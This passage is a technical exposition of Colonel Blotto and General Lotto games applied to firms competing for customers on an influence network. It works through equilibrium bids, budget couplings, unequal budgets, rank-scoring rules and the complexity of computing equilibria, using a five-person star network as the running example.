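|---|---|---|
| A random person copies a random neighbour | 1/2 | 1/8 |
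| One end of a random tie copies the other | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| A random person imposes their opinion on a random neighbour | 1/17 | 4/17 |

Under the last rule, shares are inversely proportional to degree, so the best-connected person is the least valuable. Each of the four leaves can impose its opinion only on the hub, so the hub changes its opinion often, and it divides its own influence among the leaves. *Discrete Incremental Voting* (2023) finds the same contrast between the first two rules: an opinion's chance of winning depends on its holders' ties under one and only on the number of holders under the other. A map of friendships doesn't show which rule applies. The voter model fits people who ask around before they choose, and a competitor that applied it to people who press their views on others could spend most of its budget on the wrong person.

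### When only a majority counts

The long-run values still apply if a competitor wants a majority, since a competitor that eventually wins everyone also has a majority, but they may not apply at a finite date. Suppose a firm gets paid only if it holds at least three of the star's five customers after one step. Its chances of being paid depend on which customers it won at the start, as follows.

| Leaves won at the start | Chance of a majority without the hub | Chance of a majority with the hub |
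|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 39% |
| 1 | 0% | 65% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 35% | 100% |
| 4 | 61% | 100% |

A leaf always brings 0.7 customers on average, but how much it raises the firm's chance of a majority depends on who else the firm has won. A leaf alone gives the firm no chance of a majority, because at most the leaf and the hub can side with the firm one step later. If the firm already has the hub, adding a leaf raises its chance from 39% to 65%. The hub adds 39 percentage points if the firm has won nobody else and 80 points if it has two leaves. Fixed values for each person cannot reproduce these numbers, so a competitor seeking a majority has to work with the probabilities of outcomes across the whole network.

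Convincing the people who add most to a competitor's average support may not win the most votes. *Voting-based Opinion Maximization* (Saha, Ke and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four voters whose opinions of each candidate run from 0 to 1 and who update them by averaging. The candidate can fully convince one voter before a single round of influence, and each voter then votes for whichever candidate they rate higher. Convincing voter 1 gives the highest total support, 3.30, but only two votes, because voter 1 already preferred the candidate and the two voters who preferred the rival still do. Convincing voter 3 gives a total of only 3.15 but wins all four votes, some by as little as 0.05. Convincing both voters 1 and 2 raises the total to 3.55 but still wins only three votes.

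## Dividing the budget against one rival

Suppose two firms with $1,000 each compete for the star's five customers, and the contest lasts long enough for the network values to settle. The hub then has 5/13 of the total value and each leaf has 2/13.

With the payoff Σⱼ v(j) q(j), this contest is an ordinary Blotto game in which network values replace the values of the hills. The bids don't change the network values, and the chance q(j) of winning individual j depends only on the two bids for j. Masucci and Silva can therefore use the known solution for prizes of unequal value.

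From here on, s(j) is j's value share, and a firm's payoff is its share of the total value, so the two payoffs add up to 1.

### The equilibrium bids

When both competitors have a budget of B, each one's equilibrium bid for person j is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2B·s(j). The bid averages B·s(j), so each competitor's average spending on a person is proportional to that person's network value.

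To prove this, suppose a rival bids y(j) for each person j. Its bid for j wins with probability y(j) / (2B·s(j)), or with certainty if y(j) is above the top of the range. Winning j is worth s(j), so the rival's expected gain from j is at most y(j) / (2B). Its bids total at most B, so its total expected gain is at most B / (2B), or one half. When both competitors bid this way, each expects to get exactly half, and neither can gain by changing its plan.

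When each side has $1,000, every dollar the rival bids on the hub or a leaf is worth 0.05% of the total value, until the bid reaches the top of its range. Any dollars above that are wasted. The tops of the ranges on the equal-value star are as follows.

| Target time | Highest bid for the hub | Highest bid for each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | $400 | $400 |
| 1 | $880 | $280 |
| 2 | $736 | $316 |
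| 3 | $779 | $305 |
| Long run | $769 | $308 |

Even the hub's bid has to be unpredictable. In the long-run contest it averages $385, but one time in ten it is below $77.

### Making the bids add up to the budget

So far, the equilibrium consists of five *marginal distributions*, each describing a firm's bid for one person taken by itself. If a firm drew its five bids independently, they would total $1,000 on average, but they would go over budget half the time, and the total would typically be off by about $280. The firm needs a *coupling*, a way of drawing the bids jointly that keeps each marginal distribution and always spends exactly $1,000. Roberson, in *The Colonel Blotto Game with Applications to the Economic, Military and Political Sciences*, first finds the marginal distributions and then joins them, as two separate problems.

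For three prizes, Gross and Wagner found a coupling using geometry. A player draws a triangle whose sides are proportional to the values of the prizes, draws the largest circle that fits inside it, and places a hemisphere on the circle. The player then picks a random point on the hemisphere's surface and drops it straight down into the triangle. Lines from this point to the three corners cut the triangle into three smaller ones, one on each side. Each prize gets a share of the budget proportional to the area of the smaller triangle on its side.

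The areas fill the whole triangle, so the bids add up to the budget. The marginal distributions are uniform because slices of a sphere of equal thickness have equal surface area. The distance from the dropped point to any side is therefore equally likely to take any value from zero to the circle's diameter. If the circle has radius r and the sides are a₁, a₂ and a₃, the small triangle on side a₁ has area at most a₁r, while the whole triangle has area r(a₁ + a₂ + a₃)/2. The highest bid for the first prize is thus 2a₁/(a₁ + a₂ + a₃) of the budget, or twice its value share, as the equilibrium requires.

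The star has five people, but the firm can treat two leaves as one prize and split its bid equally between them. The hub and two pairs of leaves then give a triangle with sides of 5, 4 and 4. One draw might put $600 on the hub, $250 on one pair and $150 on the other, so the leaves in the first pair get $125 each and those in the second get $75 each. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, show that three such groups are enough for an audience of any size, if no single range exceeds the budget. A supplement to Gross and Wagner's memorandum, *The Symmetric Blotto Game*, had already given a construction for equal budgets and any number of prizes.

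Two leaves in a pair always get the same bid, but a rival gains nothing by knowing this, because its expected payoff is a sum over individuals and so depends only on the marginal distributions of the bids. All couplings with the same marginals therefore do equally well against it. For three equal prizes, Gross and Wagner constructed several, including "snowflakes" of ever smaller hexagons that confine the possible allocations to an arbitrarily small area. Weinstein, in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, gives a simpler coupling in which the possible allocations form a one-dimensional set. The choice of coupling would matter if the rival's payoff depended only on winning a majority, because its chance of doing so would depend on which bids are high at the same time.

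If one person holds more than half the value, the triangle can't exist, because one side would be longer than the other two together. The top of that person's range would also be above the budget. The best plan is then to put all the money on that person, as with anyone worth half the total or more. A rival who bids less for them loses them and can win at most half the value. A rival who also bids everything on them ties for everyone and gets half the value on average.

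### What it costs to ignore influence

Suppose firm B overlooks influence and treats the five customers as equally valuable. It bids between $0 and $400 for each, which would be right if nobody influenced anyone. Firm A plays the equilibrium strategy for the long-run star. B then wins the hub 26% of the time and each leaf 62% of the time. It expects about 47.9% of the total value, or 2.39 customers instead of 2.5.

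This loss is small because, against the equilibrium strategy, a dollar earns the same return on anyone until the bid reaches the top of the range. B bids too little for the hub and too much for the leaves, but most of the misplaced money still earns that return. Only the part of a leaf's bid above $308 is wasted, which averages $10.65 per leaf, or about $43 in total. Each wasted dollar loses 0.05% of the value, which accounts for the missing 2.1%.

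B does much worse if A knows about the mistake. Since B never bids more than $400 for anyone, A can bid $400 for the hub and be sure to win it. A can also bid $150 for each leaf and win each one 37.5% of the time. A then expects 8/13 of the value, and B expects 5/13 (about 0.385), or 1.92 customers.

| Firm A's plan | Firm B's share if B ignores influence |
|---|---|
| Also ignores influence | 0.5 |
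| Plays the equilibrium strategy | 0.479 |
| Plays the best reply to B | 0.385 |

In general, a competitor that treats everyone as equally valuable lets an equally rich rival win the more valuable half of the audience outright. On a star with thousands of leaves, that competitor's share would fall to about 4/9 if the rival plays the equilibrium strategy and about 1/3 if the rival plays the best reply.

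A's best reply is risky, though, because it is a fixed allocation. If B anticipates it, B can win 8/13 of the value by bidding nothing for the hub and $250 for each leaf. A should therefore use it only with good evidence of how B will bid, such as seeing B's bids first, which a later section considers.

We can calculate the loss from smaller errors in the same way. Against the equilibrium strategy, a competitor who overestimates someone's share as s′ when it is really s loses (s′ − s)² / (2s′) of the total value. Underestimates add nothing to the loss. Suppose a firm counts each self-loop twice and so gives the hub a share of 1/3 instead of 5/13. It loses only 0.2% of the value against the equilibrium strategy but 3.8% against a rival who knows about the error. Rough network values are therefore good enough against a rival who plays the equilibrium strategy, but accuracy matters much more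 if the rival can guess what a competitor has got wrong.

### Unequal budgets

Now suppose A still has $1,000 but B has only $800. We can write A's budget as 1 and B's as b = 0.8. *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings* (Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic, 2022) gives the equilibrium bids. A bids for each person as before, uniformly between 0 and 2s(j). For each person, B bids nothing with probability 1 − b and otherwise draws a bid from the same range as A. When B does bid, the two firms are equally likely to win, so B expects b/2 of the value and A expects 1 − b/2, which here are 0.4 and 0.6.

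Bichler and Ghosh give a short proof. If B bids y for someone, it wins with a probability of at most y / (2s) and gains at most y/2, so it gains at most b/2 from its whole budget. If A bids x for someone, it wins whenever B has abandoned that person, and otherwise wins with a probability of at most x / (2s), so it gains at most s(1 − b) + bx/2. Over the whole audience, A gains at most (1 − b) + b/2, or 1 − b/2. The two limits add up to 1, so neither firm can do better when both play these strategies.

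We can use these payoffs to express the cost of ignoring influence in dollars. Suppose two firms have $1,000 each and one ignores influence. If its rival plays the equilibrium strategy, that firm does only as well as an informed firm with $957. If the rival instead plays its best reply to that firm's strategy, the firm does only as well as an informed firm with $769 would do in equilibrium.

Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden (2025), in *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games*, point out that the payoffs depend only on the ratio of the budgets and the total value, not on the value shares. If both competitors know the network, influence therefore changes where they should spend their money but not how much each wins. Two firms that each cut their budget from $1,000 to $10 would win as much as before. This is the idea behind Masucci and Silva's claim that competition can waste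 money without limit, which a later section examines.

Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden's result is for the *General Lotto game*, a version of Blotto in which a competitor has to stay within its budget only on average. In that game, the bids above are an equilibrium for any b. A Blotto competitor must stay within its budget every time, so it also needs a coupling, a way of correlating its bids that guarantees this. Perchet and colleagues proved that a coupling exists for both competitors exactly when the largest value share is at most b/2.

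The condition is necessary because B's bid for the most valuable person sometimes has to come close to the top of the range, and B can't bid more than it has. On the long-run star, the hub's range goes up to $769, so B needs at least that much, or b of at least 10/13. For the other target times, the hub's column in the table of highest bids gives the smallest budget that works against $1,000. It is $880 after one step and $736 after two, compared with $400 if nobody influences anyone. Influence can therefore concentrate so much value on a hub that a contest with a simple exact solution no longer has one.

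An earlier result by Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, in *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, covers unequal budgets only if at least three prizes share each value. That would exclude a star with a single hub. Perchet and colleagues removed this restriction, but their algorithm only approximates the coupling. Bichler and Ghosh construct it exactly, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the audience.

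With $800, their method first decides at random whom B will abandon. B can't decide about each person independently, because it has to spend the whole $800 on the people it still bids for. In one outcome, B abandons one leaf, has a 70% chance of bidding for another, and is certain to bid for the hub and the other two leaves. In another, B bids for all four leaves and has a 48% chance of bidding for the hub. The method weights such outcomes so that B abandons each person exactly 20% of the time overall.

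The method then groups the people B will certainly bid for, as in the triangle construction, which leaves at most four amounts to choose. When there are three amounts, it picks one of up to seven line segments and then a random point on that segment. Every point on these segments is an allocation that spends exactly $800. When there are four amounts, the method builds on the same construction.

### Unknown budgets and different values

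So far, each firm has known the other's budget. *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which one competitor's budget is random and the rival knows only the probability of each possible budget. On average, the competitor with the random budget never does better than it would with its average budget for certain. For example, a firm with $1,000 gets half the value against a rival with $1,000. Against the same rival, a firm with an equal chance of having $2,000 or nothing gets only 37.5% on average, even though the rival doesn't know which it has.

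The competitors may also value the same people differently. Suppose the contest on the star lasts one step and both firms have $1,000. Firm A's product is useless to the hub but earns 1.25 units from each leaf, while firm B's earns one unit from everyone. The hub accounts for half the network value for A but 44% for B.

Perchet and colleagues' formulas cover this case too. Both firms bid up to about $992 for the hub and $282 for each leaf, but each sometimes bids nothing for the people it cares less about. A always bids for the hub and bids nothing for each leaf 11% of the time. B always bids for the leaves and bids nothing for the hub 12% of the time. Each firm gets slightly more than half of the total value by its own measure (0.504 for A and 0.503 for B), because it wins more often where it has more to gain.

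This solution is weaker than the previous one. One firm's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss, so the equilibrium no longer guarantees either firm its payoff if the other departs from its equilibrium strategy. It also requires each firm to know the other's values.

### When the poorer competitor cannot afford the top bids

If B has only $600 on the long-run star, it can't make the hub bids that the simple equilibrium requires. A still can, because it has $1,000 and its highest bid is $769. By the earlier argument, A can guarantee itself at least 1 − b/2, or 0.7, and B can't get more than 0.3. In general, the richer competitor has this guarantee whenever nobody is worth more than half the total.

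However, B may get less than b/2. If it has less than $200, A can win all five people by bidding $200 for each. In Gross and Wagner's solution for two prizes, B's payoff rises in steps as its budget grows. If A has $1,000 and the two people are equally valuable, B gets a quarter of the total value with $500 to $666 and a third with $667 to $749. Most extra dollars therefore add nothing, but going from $666 to $667 adds a twelfth of the total value.

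No comparable formula exists for larger audiences with arbitrary values. Bichler and Ghosh instead give an approximation scheme that works for any two budgets, as long as the competitors agree on the values. For a chosen accuracy ε, such as 0.01, the scheme finds strategies from which neither competitor can gain more than a fraction ε of the total value by deviating. They also had to prove that the best payoffs the two sides can guarantee themselves add up to 1, because earlier papers had relied on general theorems about the existence of equilibria, and the conditions of those theorems can fail in this game.

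The scheme relies on the fact that a rival facing finitely many possible bids only needs to match one of them or bid just above it. The rival therefore chooses among the combinations of ties and wins it can afford. The scheme sets up a finite game that keeps all those combinations, then uses a learning procedure that repeatedly shifts weight towards choices that have done well. In every round, the procedure selects complete allocations that stay within the budget, and the final strategy picks one of these at random.

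The method's running time grows polynomially with the size of the audience and with 1/ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes at most about n + m²/ε⁵ operations, where n is the size of the audience and m is the smaller of n and 1/ε. For an audience the size of Epinions (75,000 users), the second term is 10 million at an accuracy of 10% (ε = 0.1) and 100 trillion at 1% (ε = 0.01). The program may run faster in practice, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that 1% accuracy is practical at that size. When the largest share is at most b/2, the exact method is much faster.

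A more obvious approach is to allow only whole-dollar bids and solve the resulting finite game. Bichler and Ghosh warn that the answer can be badly wrong. Their example has two equally valuable people and budgets in the ratio of 3 to 2. Suppose A has $300 and B has $200, and both always spend everything, so each side's bid for the first person determines its bid for the second. B bids $0, $100 or $200 for the first person, each with probability 1/3. A bids as follows.

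| A's bid for the first person | A's bid for the second person | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | $201 | 1/3 |
| $101 | $199 | 1/6 |
| $200 | $100 | 1/3 |
| $201 | $99 | 1/6 |

If bids must be in whole dollars, this is an exact equilibrium in which A gets 2/3 of the value and B gets 1/3. If bids can include cents, B can do better by bidding $99.50 for the first person and $100.50 for the second, which beats A's bids of $99 and $100. With whole dollars, B could afford to beat only one of those bids and tie the other. Turning that tie into a win raises B's share from 1/3 to 5/12, a gain of 1/12 of the total value.

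The same pattern is an equilibrium at any step size, and the gain from bidding between the steps is always 1/12, even if bids are in cents instead of dollars. The whole-dollar game may have other equilibria against which fractional bids gain less, but a program that solves the game won't necessarily find them. In Gross and Wagner's solution to the same contest, A can bid $50, $150 or $250 for the first person with equal probability, and then B can't get more than a third with any bids, whole or fractional.

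The whole-dollar answer is correct if the firms can bid only in whole dollars, as on an advertising platform with a fixed minimum increment. Otherwise, a competitor should test any computed strategy against bids just above those the strategy might make, as well as against other bids on the grid.

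## Dividing the budget against several rivals

With three or more competitors, an allocation can beat each rival separately and still come last when they all compete at once. Masucci and Silva give an example with five equally valuable customers and three firms, each with a budget of $1,000. The firms bid as follows.

| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 | Customer 4 | Customer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
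| Firm X | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Firm Y | $0 | $0 | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Firm Z | $500 | $500 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

X spreads its budget evenly, so against a single rival it wins the customers that rival neglects. It wins the first three customers against Y alone and the last three against Z alone. If all three firms compete and each customer picks only one, X wins only the customer both rivals neglect, and Y and Z win two each.

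The result also depends on how much customers spend with their second choice. Suppose each customer spends two thirds of their money with the firm they rank first and one third with the firm they rank second. The same three allocations now give X the most money. X is first with customer 3 and second with the other four, so it gets 2/3 + 4/3 = 2 units. Y and Z get 1.5 units each, because each is first with two customers and last with two, and they tie for second in customer 3's ranking.

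### Scoring by rank

A *rank-scoring rule* divides an individual's value among the competitors by the rank of their bids. Let r₁ be the fraction for the highest bidder, r₂ the fraction for the second highest, and so on. The fractions sum to 1, never rise from one place to the next, and are zero for last place. Under *winner-takes-all*, r₁ is 1 and the rest are zero. Under the *Borda* rule, which resembles a voting method of that name, the fractions fall in equal steps. They are 2/3, 1/3 and 0 with three competitors, and 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0 with four.

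The model can also represent customers who give something to every rival. If a household spends 50%, 30% and 20% of its grocery money at three supermarkets, each supermarket gets at least 20% whatever it bids. Only the remaining 40% is at stake, and 30 points of it go to the first supermarket and 10 to the second. The rule therefore divides the contested money into shares of 3/4, 1/4 and 0.

Individuals copy a neighbour's whole ranking, so network values work as before. A competitor's expected payoff is the sum, over all individuals, of the individual's network value multiplied by the fraction earned by the competitor's initial rank with that individual.

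Masucci and Silva take their approach from Myerson's *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (1993). In Myerson's model, each candidate promises something to every voter, drawing each offer independently from one distribution of non-negative values with a mean of 1. Myerson used the model to compare how strongly different electoral systems encourage candidates to favour small groups instead of appealing equally to everyone. Unlike Myerson's voters, who are all alike, Masucci and Silva's customers differ in network value.

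### Why the score must be proportional to the bid

Suppose K competitors have a budget of B each, and consider an individual with network value v in an audience with total value V. If each rival independently bids less than x with probability q, a competitor that bids x finishes in place j with probability

C(K − 1, j − 1) · q^(K − j) · (1 − q)^(j − 1),

where C(K − 1, j − 1) counts the ways to choose which rivals bid more. Multiplying each probability by rⱼ, adding up over the places and multiplying by v gives the competitor's expected score, R(q).

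Masucci and Silva look for a symmetric equilibrium, in which all competitors draw their bids from the same distribution. This distribution can't give positive probability to any single amount. If everyone sometimes bid exactly $50, a competitor could raise most of its $50 bids by a cent to win the ties, and fund the increase by dropping a few of those bids to zero. The distribution must also reach down to zero, because otherwise the lowest bids would cost money and almost always come last.

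Suppose the competitors sometimes bid close to $50 and sometimes close to $100. Instead of bidding $50, a competitor could toss a coin and bid either $100 or nothing, at the same average cost. It could also replace that coin toss with a $50 bid. If neither change raises its expected score, a $100 bid must score twice as much on average as a $50 bid. The same argument applies to any two amounts, so the expected score is proportional to the bid.

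The slope follows from the averages. Each competitor spends Bv/V on this individual on average and, by symmetry, expects a score of v/K. The score per dollar is therefore V/(KB). If F(x) is the probability that a bid is below x, then

R(F(x)) = (V/(KB)) · x,

up to a highest bid of r₁KBv/V, which always comes first. Three competitors with $1,000 each get 1/3000 of the total value per dollar, compared with 1/2000 when there were two.

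### Many small bids and a few large ones

Under winner-takes-all, a bid has to beat all K − 1 rivals, which happens with probability F(x)^(K − 1). Setting this equal to x/(KBs), where s is again the value share v/V, gives

F(x) = (x/(KBs))^(1/(K − 1)), for bids between 0 and KBs.

With two competitors, this is the uniform distribution from the previous section. With three, the cumulative distribution follows a square root, so half the bids are below a quarter of the highest.

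Under the Borda rule, a competitor's score rises by the same amount for each rival it outbids, so the competitor is in effect using the same bid in a separate two-sided contest against each rival. The equilibrium bids are therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 2Bs, however many competitors there are.

Masucci and Silva plot the winner-takes-all bids for budgets of $1,000. With four competitors and a customer who holds 1/40 of the value, more than half the bids are below $14, although the average is $25. With six competitors and a customer who holds 1/60, more than half are below $4, and the average is about $17. The average also falls between the two cases because they chose the shares to keep the highest bid at $100. Keeping the share at 1/20 isolates the effect of the number of competitors.

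| Competitors | Average bid | Median bid | Highest bid | Spending that goes into the largest tenth of bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 | $50 | $100 | 19% |
| 4 | $50 | $25 | $200 | 34% |
| 6 | $50 | $9 | $300 | 47% |

To see why the bids become so uneven, suppose six competitors all bid uniformly between $0 and $100. A $50 bid would beat any one rival half the time but all five only 3% of the time, while a $100 bid would always win. Each competitor would do better by replacing middling bids with a few very large ones. This stops helping only when a bid of half the maximum beats all five rivals half the time, which requires each rival to bid below half the maximum 87% of the time.

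In Myerson's elections, the same pattern means most voters get small promises and a few get large ones. Giertz, who uses the same model to study incomes after an election, finds that more parties lead to more inequality under both plurality voting and proportional representation. Inequality rises faster under plurality voting, even though the parties campaign the same way under both systems.

A competitor that keeps bidding as if it had one rival loses nothing as long as the others play the winner-takes-all equilibrium, because every dollar still earns the same return. But it can lose value if they don't. On the long-run star, the two-competitor bids go up to $769 for the hub and $308 for each leaf. If two firms bid this way, a third firm that bids $769 for the hub and $231 for one leaf can expect about 47% of the total value instead of one-third.

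### Average spending on each person

Masucci and Silva require every competitor's average spending on a customer to equal Bv/V. They argue that this makes an offer credible to the customer, but the requirement rules out in advance the obvious deviation of moving money from the leaves to the hub.

The equilibrium still holds without this requirement. When the rivals play it, the competitor earns at most V/(KB) per dollar, whoever they spend it on. A budget of B therefore earns them at most V/K, which they already expect. Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti prove this in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game* (2020) for winner-takes-all contests that restrict only average total spending.

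The common slope also explains why average spending is proportional to network value. If three firms each spent an average of $200 on every person in the star and scaled their bids accordingly, a dollar bid for the hub would earn 2.5 times as much as a dollar bid for a leaf, so all three would want to move money to the hub.

### Bids larger than the whole budget

Masucci and Silva also treat the audience as essentially infinite, so that each competitor can draw its bids independently. In a large audience, high and low bids mostly cancel out. With three competitors, winner-takes-all scoring and 1,000 equally valuable customers, a competitor's total spending typically differs from its budget by about 3%. On the five-person star, with a budget of $1,000, the difference is typically about $440.

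A large audience isn't enough if one person is worth a large share of the total. On a star with thousands of leaves, the hub accounts for about a third of the long-run value, and total spending is typically off by about $300. Masucci and Silva cap each customer's intrinsic value, but influence can still concentrate network value on one customer.

A game with an infinite audience and strict budgets can still have an equilibrium if no single person stands out. Jayanti (2021), in *Nash Equilibria of The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game on Arbitrary Measure Spaces*, replaces the list of prizes with a continuous territory, such as a country where mobile networks compete for coverage. The paper finds an equilibrium for any number of equally funded competitors that must stay within budget every time.

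The star is much harder. With three competitors and budgets of $1,000, the winner-takes-all bids for the hub run up to 3 × $1,000 × 5/13, or $1,154. About 7% of these bids are above $1,000, so no coupling can keep this strategy within a strict budget. Without influence, the highest bid for each of the five people would be $600 and the problem wouldn't arise.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that three equally funded competitors can keep to strict budgets if no prize is worth more than a third of the total. For three equal prizes, a competitor picks a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The squares of the point's three coordinates add up to 1, so each square can set the share of the budget bid on one prize. For example, with a budget of $1,000, a point with coordinates of about 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33 gives bids of $640, $250 and $110.

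Each coordinate is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, which is the property of spheres that Gross and Wagner used for two players. Its square is therefore below any fraction a with probability √a, as the equilibrium requires of the marginal distributions.

For more than three prizes, Boix-Adserà and colleagues give each prize an arrow in three-dimensional space, whose squared length is three times the prize's share of the total value. The bid on a prize depends on how closely the random point lines up with its arrow. The competitor multiplies the point's coordinates by the arrow's, adds the products, squares the sum and multiplies by the budget. Boix-Adserà and colleagues choose the arrows' directions so that the bids always add up to the budget, using a method that takes a number of steps proportional to the number of prizes. The method works only if no arrow is longer than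 1, so no prize can have more than one third of the total value.

Their other result covers any number of competitors, K, if the prizes can be split into K sets of equal value. For example, if four firms compete for eight equally valuable customers, the customers can be split into four pairs. Each firm draws four random amounts that add up to its budget and have the right marginal distributions, assigns one amount to each pair, and divides it equally between the two customers. The result doesn't cover three competitors on the star, because the star's network values, in the proportions 5, 2, 2, 2 and 2, can't be split into three equal sets.

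A theorem from probability theory points to a more general answer. In *Joint Mixability*, Wang and Wang (2015) study when random amounts with given distributions can have a constant total. According to *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (2015), they proved that amounts with decreasing densities, meaning that larger values are always less likely, can have a constant total exactly when the distributions satisfy an inequality on their means. For bids that start at zero, the inequality means that no bid can exceed the average total, which here is the budget. The winner-takes-all bids have decreasing densities, so strict budgets should work for any number of competitors if no value share exceeds 1/K, although Boix-Adserà and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

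Whether the star has a solution of this kind depends on the scoring rule. The table shows the long-run equilibrium bids for three competitors with budgets of $1,000 each. The average bid for the hub is $385 under every rule.

| Score for first, second and third place | Median bid for hub | Highest bid for hub | Highest bid for each leaf | Can the bids always total $1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (winner-takes-all) | $288 | $1,154 | $462 | No |
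| 3/4, 1/4, 0 | $361 | $865 | $346 | Yes |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 (Borda) | $385 | $769 | $308 | Yes |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | $433 | $577 | $231 | No |

The Borda bids are uniform, so the condition that Perchet and colleagues proved for two competitors with equal budgets applies, and no person's share of the total value may exceed one half. Under the last rule, competitors aim only to avoid third place, and most bids are close to the maximum. This rule fails for the opposite reason to winner-takes-all. A competitor that bids almost nothing for the hub has to spend almost $1,000 on the leaves, but the maximum bids for all four leaves total only $923.

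With two competitors, a person worth too much for the usual solution was also worth the whole budget, but with three, a person can be worth too much for the usual solution and still not be worth the whole budget. If all three firms put everything on one person, each gets a third of the total value, but a firm that instead bids for everyone else wins all the value outside that person. Putting everything on one person is therefore an equilibrium only if that person is worth at least two thirds of the total. The hub's share of 5/13 is below that threshold but too large for the square-root bids. For such cases, Boix-Adserà and colleagues rely on a general existence theorem of the kind that Bichler and Ghosh warn about.

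The problem is simpler if competitors can only choose whether to approach each person, as with home visits. Boix-Adserà and colleagues call this Boolean Blotto. Each competitor can approach a limited number of people, and those who approach the same person split that person's value equally. If nobody approaches a person, all the competitors share the value. Their paper gives equilibria for any number of equally funded competitors and any values, and an efficient way to sample from them approximately. As the number of competitors grows, each competitor's chance of approaching a person becomes roughly proportional to that person's value. On the long-run star, if there were many firms with two visits each, each firm would visit the hub about 77% of the time and each leaf about 31%.

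### Unequal budgets and more than one equilibrium

In *Multiplayer General Lotto Blotto game*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2024) let competitors have different budgets and value the prizes differently, but require each competitor to stay within budget only on average. They give the example of research groups that enter machine-learning competitions every day, where the group that uses the most computing power on a task wins. A group can use less than its budget one day and more another.

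An equilibrium always exists. The proof first restricts bids to a grid, then makes the grid finer and shows that the equilibria of the restricted games approach an equilibrium of the original game. A version of the proportionality rule still holds. Each competitor earns the same return from an extra dollar on every prize it contests, but that return can differ between competitors.

When several competitors contest one prize, their bids all have the same upper limit. The richest competitor always bids, as does any other with the same budget. Poorer ones sometimes bid nothing. Those with less than the second-largest budget also avoid small bids, and the smaller their budget, the larger their smallest nonzero bid. A small bid wins mainly when the other competitors bid nothing, and a poor competitor's rivals do that less often than it does.

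A contest can have several equilibria. Liu and colleagues give an example with budgets of 10, 6 and 6 and two prizes worth 1 each. In one, every competitor divides their average spending equally between the prizes. In another, the richest still does this, but one of the poorer two spends 4 on the first prize and 2 on the second, while the other does the reverse.

The highest bids are 12.55 in the first equilibrium and 11.92 in the second. For the poorer competitors, each unit of budget wins an expected number of prizes equal to 1 divided by the highest bid. They expect 0.48 prizes each if they spread their money evenly and 0.50 if they specialise, while the richest competitor's expected winnings fall from 1.04 to 0.99. To gain by specialising, each poorer competitor has to know which prize the other will favour.

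The same thing can happen with equal budgets. Suppose firms X, Y and Z have $1,000 each and compete for three equally valuable customers. X bids only for customers 1 and 2, Y only for 2 and 3, and Z only for 3 and 1. Each firm splits its budget between its two customers uniformly at random. If X bids $500 for customer 1, it beats Z half the time. The same bid for customer 3 would have to beat both Y and Z, which would happen only a quarter of the time. No firm gains by bidding for the customer it skips, so this is an equilibrium, even with strict budgets. Each firm wins one customer on average, just as it would if all three used the square-root bids.

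An equilibrium strategy also protects a competitor less than it did against one rival, because two rivals can leave the competitor with less than its equilibrium share, whether they mean to or not. Suppose X uses the square-root bids for these three customers, while Y bids $500 for each of the first two and Z bids $1,000 for the third. X beats $500 only 29% of the time and never beats $1,000, so it wins an average of 0.59 customers instead of one.

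Liu and colleagues also find that competitors may concentrate on very few prizes. They assume that the ratio between the values of any two prizes is different for every competitor. At most three competitors then contest both prizes in any given pair, so with n competitors and m prizes, a competitor contests fewer than 1 + m√(3/n) prizes on average. With 25 competitors and five people to win over, the limit is 2.73. With three competitors it is 6, which is no restriction when there are only five people. The result also doesn't apply if the competitors agree on the values.

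### When competitors value people differently

Network values are built from intrinsic values, so competitors that disagree about the intrinsic values usually disagree about the network values too.

Suppose three firms compete on the star for one step. Firm A can sell only to the leaves, and equally to each of them, firm B can sell equally to everyone, and firm C can sell only to leaf 1. Their shares of network value are as follows.

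| | Hub | Leaf 1 | Each other leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Firm B | 44% | 14% | 14% |
| Firm C | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All three competitors want the hub, including the two that can't sell it anything, but they value the leaves differently. The formula for a symmetric equilibrium no longer applies.

Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, show that an equilibrium can then be very hard to compute. In their model, each competitor has a whole number of indivisible units, and tied competitors share the prize equally. Finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient way to find one. This class includes finding a Nash equilibrium in any two-player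 game. An equilibrium counts as approximate here if no competitor could gain more than c/n by changing strategy alone, where n is the number of competitors, c is some fixed constant and payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

This is true even if every competitor has only three units. The difficulty comes from the way the competitors' incentives depend on one another, not from the number of possible allocations, since there are just 35 ways to place three units on the star. Bichler and Ghosh build contests that imitate logic circuits. They describe this as the main challenge of the proof, because two competitors affect each other only through who bids more for a prize.

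When each competitor has one unit, they each pick a single prize and gain less from it the more others pick it. A fast algorithm can then find an equilibrium in which no one randomises. The case of two units is still open. Even with one unit each and agreed values, finding an equilibrium becomes PPAD-hard if ties can favour particular competitors, such as an incumbent or a well-known brand.

PPAD-hardness concerns the worst cases, and three firms competing for one market may never face anything like them. The result for equal tie-breaking also depends on competitors valuing the same people differently, and influence can gradually remove those differences. In a long enough contest on the star, firms A, B and C would have almost the same value shares. If the firms also have equal budgets that they must stay within only on average, the symmetric bids are close to an equilibrium. In short contests,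 and in audiences made up of separate groups, the firms can still disagree about whom to pursue.

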